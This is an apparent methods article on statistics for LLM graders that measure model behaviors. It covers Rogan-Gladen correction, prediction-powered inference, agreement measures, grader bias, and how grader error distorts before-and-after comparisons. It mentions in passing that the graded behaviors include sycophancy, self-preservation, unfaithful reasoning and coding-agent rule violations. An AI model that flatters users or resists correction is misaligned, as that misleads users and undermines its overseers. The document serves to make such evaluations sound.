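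The same mistake in sensitivity would hardly matter. If sensitivity is 0.89 and the developer assumes 0.90, the corrected rate is 1.98% when the true rate is 2%. At that true rate, an error in specificity has 49 times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity, because there are 49 clean outputs for every output with the behavior. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the same ratio for a different estimator and conclude that when failures are rare, it is more important to estimate the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) accurately.

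Estimating specificity precisely takes a lot of labels. Suppose people label 100 outputs as clean, and the grader leaves 95 of them unflagged. The estimated specificity is 0.95, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. If the grader flags 6.7% of all outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to about 5%. Narrowing the interval for specificity to plus or minus one percentage point would take about 1,800 labeled clean outputs.

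### An interval that covers both sources of uncertainty

A developer who reports a corrected rate should therefore also report how uncertain the correction is. Lee and colleagues do this with a confidence interval adapted from earlier work on disease prevalence. It starts from the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *r*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / J²

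Here *f* is the flagged share among *n* graded outputs, *r* is the corrected rate, and Sp and Se are specificity and sensitivity. The calibration set, whose outputs have both a grader verdict and a reference label, contains *m*₀ clean outputs and *m*₁ outputs with the behavior. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the flagged share, in specificity and in sensitivity. To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, adjust the flagged share similarly, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

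In the 2% example, 10,000 graded outputs and a calibration set of 100 clean outputs and 100 with the behavior give an interval from 0 to about 6.1%. The specificity term makes up about 99% of the sum in the brackets, so grading a million outputs instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70, 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, it contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Except near the rate where the errors cancel, an interval built from the raw flagged share almost never contained the true rate, because it was narrow and centered on the wrong value.

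Since specificity matters most here, clean outputs should get most of the labels. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a pilot set of about ten outputs of each kind, estimating the error rates from it, and then dividing the remaining labels so that

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*f* − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

In the example, the ratio is about 9.8, so 200 labels would split into roughly 182 clean outputs and 18 with the behavior. This narrows the interval only a little, to between 0 and about 5.5%.

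The rule also assumes that the developer can find outputs with and without the behavior. At a true rate of 2%, someone would have to read about 900 randomly chosen outputs to find 18 with the behavior. Taking those 18 from the outputs the grader flagged would be quicker, but the grader has already caught all of those, so its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

### When human labels alone do better

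People who label outputs to check the grader could instead label a random sample and report the rate they find. If they labeled 200 outputs and found the behavior in four, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 5.0%. This interval is narrower than either one above, even though it doesn't use the 10,000 graded outputs.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimator beats this simpler method, assuming unlimited graded outputs and a calibration set drawn at random. For the grader in the example, the corrected rate has the lower variance only if the true rate is between about 7.6% and 86.5%. At a true rate of 2%, the developer would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match the precision of a plain count by people. Specificity would have to rise from 0.95 to about 0.986 for the correction to be worthwhile at that rate.

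If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and no higher than about 0.854, human labels alone give an estimate with lower variance than one that uses the grader, whatever the true rate.

Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences. Predicting which answer a user will prefer is a different task from detecting sycophancy, so these results may not carry over.

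The correction can make results worse. Lee and colleagues used graders to rank six models by how often users preferred them, with people's votes on 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw scores never produced the right order in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected scores did so in 37. But with GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right in 86 splits and the corrected scores in only 46, because GPT-4.1's errors were small enough that noise from the calibration set did more harm than the bias. When the calibration set grew to 40% of the data, correction helped again, with the corrected scores giving 75 correct rankings and the raw scores 61.

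### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the method for yes-or-no verdicts. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the grader judges both that sample and the rest. The estimate is then

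labeled rate + λ × (flagged share of unlabeled outputs − flagged share of labeled outputs)

In the original PPI, the weight λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the variance as small as possible.

Suppose that people find the behavior in 5 of 200 randomly chosen outputs, or 2.5%. The grader flags 7.5% of those outputs but only 6.7% of the 10,000 unlabeled ones, so the labeled sample probably contains slightly more real cases than usual. PPI subtracts the whole difference of 0.8 points and gives 1.7%. PPI++ should give this difference less weight, because most of the grader's flags are false. The best weight for this grader at a true rate of 2% is about 0.26, which gives about 2.3%.

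Neither version requires estimating the grader's sensitivity or specificity. On average, the grader's false flags raise the flagged share by the same amount in the labeled and unlabeled outputs, so subtracting one share from the other cancels their effect. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, however inaccurate the grader is.

PPI depends on the labeled outputs being a random sample of the outputs whose rate the developer wants to know. If the calibration set instead had 100 clean outputs and 100 with the behavior, the labeled rate would be 50% and the grader would flag 47.5%. PPI would add the 2.5-point difference to the 6.7% the grader flags overall, and so estimate 9.2% for a behavior with a true rate of 2%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would still give 2%, because it takes only the error rates within each group from the calibration set. This is Lee and colleagues' main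 argument for using Rogan-Gladen. In their simulation, they held the true rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's rate from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased among the five estimators they compared.

But the Rogan-Gladen estimator assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the calibration set and on the outputs under study. If the labeled examples are blatant, the grader might catch 90% of them but only 60% of the subtler cases the model actually produces. In the 2% example, the corrected rate would then be 1.3%. Reusing a calibration set for a second model requires the same assumption. A random sample of the model's own outputs seems safer when the developer can get one, and PPI++ is then usually the better choice.

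### How the estimators compare

Chen and colleagues derive a variance formula for each estimator. The following table applies these formulas to the same grader (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95), assuming 200 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 further graded outputs. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction.

| | True rate 2% | True rate 30% |
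|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.99 | 3.24 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.85 | 2.11 |
| PPI | 1.58 | 1.86 |
| PPI++ | 0.87 | 1.77 |

When 30% of outputs show the behavior, all three methods that use the grader are much more precise than human labels alone, and PPI++ gives 200 labels the precision of about 670. At 2%, Rogan-Gladen and PPI are less precise than human labels alone. PPI++ is slightly more precise, giving 200 labels the precision of about 257. The figures in the 2% column are rough because the formulas are approximations for large samples, and a sample of 200 contains only about four outputs with the behavior at that rate.

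A stricter grader would help more with a rare behavior, even if it missed more cases. Suppose a higher cutoff raises specificity to 0.99 and lowers sensitivity to 0.70. J falls from 0.85 to 0.69, but at a true rate of 2% and with plenty of graded outputs, PPI++ would reduce the variance of the estimate from human labels by 40% instead of 23%. J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so it's a poor guide for choosing a cutoff when nearly all outputs are clean.

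Chen and colleagues also compared the estimators in simulations. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 outputs, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and sensitivity and specificity were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. For each combination of these settings, they generated 1,000 datasets and calculated 90% confidence intervals.

The raw flagged share was badly biased in many settings, and its intervals often missed the true rate. Intervals from all the corrected estimators contained the true rate about as often as they should, or more often, but they differed in width. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. With both at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

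Two other methods performed about as well as PPI++. One uses maximum likelihood to estimate the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together from all the data. The other is based on the efficient influence function, which is used to find the lowest variance any method can achieve. It first estimates how often flagged and unflagged outputs really show the behavior. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, both methods are equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight.

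They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. There were 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and their J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues treated a random 10% of the votes as labeled, and repeated this 1,000 times. These were the average widths of the 90% intervals:

| | Average width |
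|---|---|
| PPI++, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true value, which is unsurprising because an interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible rate. Intervals based on the raw flagged share nearly always contained the true value for one pairing of grader and models, where the grader's errors happened to cancel out, but never did for several other pairings.

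These results are good evidence for preferring PPI++ to Rogan-Gladen when the labels come from a random sample. They are weaker evidence for using a grader at all, because Chen and colleagues did not compare either method with using human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a true rate near 50%, a simple 90% interval from the labels alone would be about 0.25 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals, so graders this weak seem to have added almost nothing. The simulations also include no true rate below 10%, so they don't test these methods on a behavior as rare as 2%.

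### Where the corrections break

The Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the flagged share and in the estimated error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a real case in which two graders judged whether Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly. One grader had an estimated J of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The true J could therefore have been zero, which would make the correction impossible, or slightly negative, which would reverse it. The other grader had an estimated J of 0.18. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

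PPI++ works better when J is near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the best weight approaches zero as J does, so the estimate approaches the labeled rate. The grader then doesn't improve the estimate, but using it does little harm. The original PPI lacks this protection because its weight stays at 1.

A calibration set with few positives (outputs with the behavior) causes problems for every method. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, a calibration set of 20 might contain only about three positives, and the typical error in estimated sensitivity was then 0.3, compared with 0.1 for specificity. If the set contains no positives, sensitivity is undefined and the developer can't use the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

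PPI++ fails less visibly. At a true rate of 2%, about 13% of random samples of 100 outputs contain no positives. The labels then show no relationship between the grader's verdicts and the behavior, so the estimated weight and the estimated rate are both zero. The usual variance formula also gives zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never shows the behavior, since finding no cases in 100 outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

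When labels are scarce but include some positives, Shen and colleagues suggest restricting the maximum likelihood method to plausible error rates. They calculate 75% intervals for sensitivity and the false-positive rate from the labeled data, and require each estimate to fall within its interval. This adds a little bias but lowers variance. They tested the method on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, by estimating how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The average squared error was around 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. Splitting the outputs by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when there were few labels. A 9% gain may not justify the extra complexity, but the split could be worthwhile if the grader reports a usable confidence score.

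Corrected rates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is negative whenever the share of outputs the grader flags is below its estimated false-positive rate. This is common for rare behaviors. In the 2% example with 100 labeled clean outputs, the estimate is negative if the grader wrongly flags seven or more of them, which happens about 23% of the time when the true false-positive rate is 5%.

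Lee and colleagues' code replaces negative estimates with zero. This makes each estimate look sensible, but it biases the average upward because it raises some estimates and lowers none. Readers may also take a zero to mean that the behavior is absent, when it only means that the calibration set was too small to distinguish a 2% rate from zero. Reporting the original negative estimate with its interval would avoid both problems.

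## How far graders agree with people, each other and themselves

Correcting the share of outputs a grader flags requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but many papers publish only an agreement figure. That figure may measure how well the grader agrees with people, with other graders, or with its own earlier verdicts on the same outputs, or how well people agree with each other. Only the grader's agreement with people is direct evidence of its accuracy, and even that is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other.

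### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two sets of verdicts match. It is easy to understand, but it rewards a grader for always giving the commoner verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own flag rate but chose which items to flag at random. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative below that.

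Take again the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which flags 6.7% of outputs when the true rate is 2%. Its verdicts match people's on 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 94.9% of outputs, and chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.067 + 0.98 × 0.933 = 0.9157. Kappa is then (0.949 − 0.9157) / 0.0843, or about 0.40. The next table applies the same grader to behaviors that are more or less common:

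| True rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Raw agreement if the grader never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 50.0% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 90.0% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 | 98.0% |
| 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.14 | 99.5% |

The grader's J is 0.85 in every row. Raw agreement barely changes, but kappa falls from 0.85 to 0.14 only because the behavior becomes rarer. A correction that makes the behavior rarer will therefore tend to lower kappa even if the grader's error rates stay the same.

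Low prevalence can push kappa toward zero but can't make it negative, because kappa is negative only when J is too. Blaming a negative kappa on rarity can therefore excuse a bad grader. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares graders with human annotators on violations by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity. But if people flag one output out of 100 and the grader flags only a different one, the grader has missed the one real case, even though raw agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01.

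*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1 instead. For yes-or-no verdicts, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement. At a true rate of 2%, a grader that never flags anything would have a PABAK of 0.96 and an AC1 of 0.98. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known, and that J is the better measure. Publishing the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would be better still, because readers could then calculate any of these statistics.

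Some published gaps between raw agreement and kappa have another cause. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. Raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa, which the paper attributes to chance agreement of about one third. But at that level of chance agreement, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78, and the paper reports about 0.48. Much of the difference is probably because the raw figures leave out comparisons that people called ties.

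### Rank correlation and Bloom's validation

When a grader gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the outputs by each rater's scores and calculate how closely the two rankings match. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, which can hide a large difference in the scores themselves:

| Transcript | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
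|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Grader's score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In this invented example, the rank correlation is 1. But with a cutoff of 7, the person's scores give a rate of 25% and the grader's give 50%.

Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom by hand-labeling 40 transcripts, which covered 12 behaviors, and having 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. These two models also agreed with each other more than any other pair did.

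Gupta and colleagues had refined the grading prompts by looking at these two models' failures, and they acknowledge that this probably helped the models. The ranking of the 11 models is therefore not a fair comparison. But they labeled the 40 transcripts after finalizing the grader, so the prompts were not fitted to those labels.

With only 40 transcripts, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. There are only three or four transcripts for each of the 12 behaviors, so a developer learns little about how well the grader handles any one of them.

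Because the cutoff matters more than the full ordering, Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The team found no systematic error in the few cases where one score was low and the other high. The causes included transcripts full of jargon and different readings of borderline behavior. Agreement within these groups is more relevant to Bloom's rates than the correlation, because the high group starts at Bloom's cutoff of 7. It would be less reassuring for a model whose outputs mostly score near the cutoff, between 5 and 8.

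### How far people agree with one another

For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) collected 10 human sentiment ratings for each of 501 sentences and 15 human toxicity ratings for each of 521 sentences. Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was 0.86 for sentiment but only 0.68 for toxicity. Language models agreed much more closely with people's average toxicity rating, with an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94 depending on how detailed the prompt was.

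This doesn't show that models judge toxicity better than people do, because averaging 15 ratings removes most of each rater's quirks, and nearly anyone will match the average better than they match another individual. Suppose each person gives the consensus verdict on 92% of outputs and their mistakes are independent. Two people would then agree on about 85% of outputs, while a grader that always gave the consensus verdict would agree with each of them on 92%. An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the paper reports how many people's ratings went into each label.

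In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) estimated a human ceiling for some of their 20 datasets by comparing individual people's labels with the combined ones. GPT-4o nearly reached the ceiling on QAGS, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.74. On DICES-990, a set of safety judgments, the ceiling was only 0.27 and GPT-4o scored −0.24. Random mistakes would give a kappa near zero, so a value that far below zero suggests that GPT-4o and the annotators understood safety differently. Current models may do better.

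Agreement also varies between criteria in the same rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests graders on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Its seven criteria include whether the reply validates a delusion. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini. A developer who wants to correct only one of these behaviors needs the kappa for that criterion.

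Agreement with people can also overstate a grader's accuracy. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they share a bias. If human raters and the grader both mistake a polite tone for honest disagreement, the grader will pass validation but underestimate the rate of sycophancy.

### Whether a grader repeats its verdicts

Gupta and colleagues also had graders score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and the variation grew with the average score. A grader like GPT-5 would therefore give noisier scores to a baseline model that shows the behavior strongly than to a corrected model that rarely shows it.

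A grader that gives the same verdicts when a test is repeated can still be biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any grader (0.992) but was also the most biased by the order of the answers. It chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen that position 50% of the time.

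*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test for this kind of inconsistency. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the grader compares every pair of answers in both orders. Sage counts how often the two verdicts conflict, so it needs no human labels. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash and are much closer in quality.

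Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts on the two orders of a pair conflicted for 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat's conflicted for 14.3% and 43.6%, although the paper's abstract describes both models as failing in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The figures for people were 14.5% and 33.2%, but different people judged each order, so they include disagreement between people and don't show how often one person would contradict themselves.

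These percentages don't apply directly to a disposition rate, because a grader that scores one output at a time has no order to swap. But its verdicts are probably least stable for outputs near the cutoff, just as the percentages are higher for hard pairs than for easy ones.

Feng and colleagues think some of the inconsistency arises because graders change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had the grader write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, conflicts fell by 16.1%. A developer measuring a disposition normally supplies a fixed rubric, but if the rubric is vague, the grader's criteria may still change.

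Repeated grading also gives a baseline for other tests. If a developer rewords a rubric and 6% of verdicts change, that means little if 5% change when the wording stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that kappa doesn't subtract this background variation, so a noisy grader can have a low kappa between two wordings even if the rewording has little effect.

### Noise and shared errors

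Grading each output several times reduces a grader's random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of clean outputs. If these errors are random and could happen on any clean output, the developer can grade each output five times and take the majority verdict, which reduces false flags to about 0.1%. If the grader misreads the same 5% of outputs every time, the majority verdict will still wrongly flag 5%.

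Using several different graders can remove errors particular to one model. If three graders each flag 5% of clean outputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote flags about 0.7%. But if all three are wrong about the same outputs, the vote is no more accurate than a single grader.

Real panels seem to fall between these extremes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different models cut the average deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When all three used the same prompt and rating scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Averaging three independent biases centered on zero would cut the deviation by about 42%, so the models must have shared some of their error.

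Graders that rated toxicity from −3 to 3 gave scores averaging 0.31 points too high after conversion to a 1–7 scale, perhaps because they took zero to mean neutral. A large panel using the −3 to 3 scale would share this error, so its average would still be about 0.31 points too high. In Sage, a panel of three strong models had a conflict rate of 24.5% on hard pairs, only slightly lower than its best member's 25.0%.

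High agreement among graders is weak evidence that they don't share errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's graders had an alpha of 0.96 with one another on toxicity, slightly above their agreement with people. Only a comparison with human labels can reveal a mistake that every grader makes, and it won't if the people make the same mistake.

### How prompts and models change the errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested yes-or-no verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and graders who were given the verified answers decided whether each response was correct. There were 60 grader designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. All 60 agreed on 429 responses, at least 90% agreed on another 124, and the remaining 47 counted as ambiguous.

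| Prompt | Accuracy on the 124 | Accuracy on the 47 | Share of all errors that accept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 98.1% | 61.8% | 81.3% |
| Short, with examples | 97.7% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| Long, with detailed rules | 93.6% | 66.3% | 52.4% |

A person decided the correct label for the 47 ambiguous answers, and the majority verdict of the grader designs served as the correct label for the rest. Every grader therefore counted as correct on the 429 unanimous answers. This means the overall accuracy of 96.5% partly measures how far graders agree with one another, and would not reveal an error that most of them share.

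The last column, which the paper calls leniency, directly affects a measured rate. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. With the minimal prompt, graders accepted about 330 wrong answers and rejected 76 right ones, which overstated the share of correct answers by 2.1 points. With the long prompt, they accepted about 249 wrong answers and rejected 226 right ones, which overstated it by only 0.2 points. The long prompt led to more mistakes but a more accurate rate, because the two kinds of mistake nearly canceled out.

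That balance would not hold for a different set of answers, so it isn't a reason to prefer long prompts. It does show that changing a prompt can move the measured rate by a couple of points while accuracy hardly changes. Changing the model affected the direction of errors even more. On the 124 answers, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Lowering reasoning effort had no meaningful effect on accuracy or leniency.

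### When more than one rate is defensible

On the 47 ambiguous answers, two grader designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Those questions had verified answers, so someone could settle the disagreements. For a behavior such as sycophancy, informed people may apply the same rubric carefully and still disagree, because the rubric doesn't define where polite encouragement ends and sycophancy begins. Adding more graders would then produce a majority opinion without settling the definition.

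A developer can check whether annotators disagree because of carelessness or because of the rubric by showing them the outputs they labelled differently. An annotator who missed a sentence will usually change their verdict. If each annotator can defend their verdict from the rubric, the rubric is at fault, and the developer should either add a rule for such cases or report the rate with and without them.

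Counting disputed cases can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 10% of a baseline's outputs are clearly sycophantic and another 15% are disputed. After a correction, 4% are clearly sycophantic and 24% are disputed. The rate fell from 10% to 4% if only the clear cases count, but rose from 25% to 28% if the disputed ones count too. Reporting both rates is more useful than reporting either one, because together they show that the correction turned some blatant flattery into milder flattery, and that the milder kind became more common overall.

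### Separating grader effects from model effects

A single agreement figure doesn't say whether a grader is erratic or just consistently strict. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model that estimates these things separately. For scores from 1 to 10, it assumes that each score reflects an underlying continuous value:

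underlying value = average + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

Estimated cutpoints divide this scale into the ten possible scores. The grader effect is how lenient or strict a grader is overall, and the model effect is how the tested models differ. The grader-by-model effect is how much a grader's leniency changes with the model it is grading, for instance if it favors its own outputs. Researchers can add terms for individual questions or response length.

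With many graders, the method can estimate the average difference between people and language models as groups, while allowing each grader to be stricter or more lenient than its group's average. Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for every effect and for agreement statistics.

In one example, Krippendorff's alpha among the graders was below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. In the fitted model, people consistently gave higher scores than the automated graders, but there was little sign that graders disagreed about particular questions. Alpha rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's constant shift. A developer could deal with such a shift by adjusting the cutoff, whereas erratic scores would call for repeated grading or a different grader.

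All the examples in the paper use simulated data. They show that the method can find effects known to be present, but not how often real graders disagree for these reasons. Estimating a grader-by-model effect relative to people also requires human scores for outputs from both models, and collecting those scores accounts for most of the cost.

A constant grader effect on the underlying scale changes the measured rate by an amount that depends on the true rate. A grader that is one unit more generous with high scores would turn a rate of 50% into 73%, but a rate of 2% into only about 5%. If a correction lowered the true rate from 50% to 2%, this grader's scores would show a drop of 68 percentage points instead of 48, even though it is equally generous to both models.

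### Tuning a grader on its validation labels

Developers often improve a grader by finding outputs where it disagrees with people and rewriting its prompt. If they then report agreement on the same outputs, the figure will be too high. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a grader that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 code directories, the grader matched the reference score exactly on 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it matched on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still matched on those 12, it matched on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

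Overfitting is a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one. Twelve matches out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%, so luck may have played a part. Also, senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a language model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels.

Rewriting the rubric did not help on the full set. Agreement started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% over four rounds of changes. It reached 51.9% when Wahi kept the rubric unchanged and had the grader write its reasons before its score instead of after. That change is easy and worth trying, but it produced agreement on only three more directories than the original prompt, and choosing the best of six prompts on the same 54 directories makes that prompt look somewhat better than it is.

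The usual remedy is to split the labeled outputs before tuning, revise the prompt on one part, and use the other part only to estimate the final sensitivity and specificity. If the developer then revises the prompt again because the estimate is disappointing, the held-out labels have become tuning labels, and the next estimate needs newly labeled outputs.

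## How grader error distorts before-and-after comparisons

A developer evaluating a correction wants to know the difference between the baseline model's rate and the corrected model's. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference has the right direction but is too small. If the error rates differ, they can create a difference where none exists or hide a real improvement.

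### From the true change to the measured change

Since the share of outputs that a grader flags is (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, subtracting the baseline's share from the corrected model's gives

measured change = J × true change + error shift

Here J is the grader's J on the baseline's outputs. The error shift is the part of the measured change that comes from a change in the grader's error rates:

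error shift = *r* × change in sensitivity − (1 − *r*) × change in specificity

where *r* is the corrected model's true rate.

Epidemiologists call error non-differential when sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, and differential when either differs. The error shift is zero when error is non-differential. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) applies the same decomposition to successive versions of AI agents.

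As with a single rate, specificity matters most when the behavior is rare, as it should be after a successful correction. At a true rate of 10%, a one-point fall in specificity adds 0.9 points to the measured change, while a one-point fall in sensitivity subtracts only 0.1 points.

### Three comparisons with one grader

Suppose that a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the baseline, so J is 0.85. The baseline shows the behavior in 20% of outputs, and the grader flags 22%. The following table gives three possible results after a correction:

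| Grader's errors on the corrected model | True rate | Flagged share | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the baseline | 20% → 10% | 22% → 13.5% | −8.5 points |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.60 | 20% → 20% | 22% → 16% | −6 points |
| Specificity falls to 0.85 | 20% → 10% | 22% → 22.5% | +0.5 points |

When the grader's error rates stay the same, the true fall of 10 points shrinks to 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points. The relative reduction shrinks more, because false flags inflate both rates. The correction halved the behavior, but the flagged share fell by only 39%. The relative reduction shrinks even further for rarer behaviors. A true fall from 2% to 1% would appear as a fall from 6.7% to 5.85%, or about 13%. Still, as long as J is above zero, non-differential error can't create a change or reverse one, so a developer who only wants to know whether the rate fell can use the flagged shares.

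When sensitivity falls to 0.60, the correction has not changed how often the model shows the behavior, but the grader misses more of it. The error shift is 0.20 × −30 points, which accounts for the whole measured fall of 6 points. With 1,000 outputs from each model, a standard 95% interval for the change would run from about −9.4 to −2.6 points, so the fall would be statistically significant. Grading 10,000 outputs from each model would narrow the interval to between −7.1 and −4.9 points, but it would still be centered on the same false fall.

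When specificity falls to 0.85, the extra false flags add 0.90 × 10 = 9 points to the measured rate, which is more than the 8.5-point drop the grader would otherwise have measured. The measured rate therefore rises by 0.5 points, and a developer might abandon this correction even though it halved the behavior.

### Reusing the baseline's calibration

A developer often has labels for the baseline's outputs but none for the corrected model's. The developer can estimate sensitivity and specificity from those labels and apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator to both models, as long as the grader's errors haven't changed. In that case, a measured rate of 13.5% becomes (13.5 − 5) / 0.85 = 10%, which is the true rate.

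When sensitivity has fallen to 0.60, the same calculation gives an estimated rate of (16 − 5) / 0.85 = 12.9% for the corrected model, which increases the false fall from 6 points to 7.1. When specificity has fallen to 0.85, the estimate is 20.6%, and the developer still sees no improvement.

In general, reusing the baseline's calibration gives

estimated change = true change + error shift / J

The correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies the error shift. An error shift of 6 points would become about 7 at a J of 0.85 and 20 at a J of 0.30.

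Reusing the baseline's error rates can be better or worse than using the flagged shares, depending on the direction and size of the error shift. Suppose again that the true fall is 10 points and that J is 0.85. An error shift that exaggerates the fall partly cancels the shrinkage, so reuse is worse than using the flagged shares once the shift exceeds about 0.7 points. If the shift hides the fall instead, reuse is better until the shift exceeds 8.5 points, at which point the flagged shares no longer show any fall. These thresholds assume that the developer knows the baseline's error rates exactly, and uncertainty about them makes reuse less attractive.

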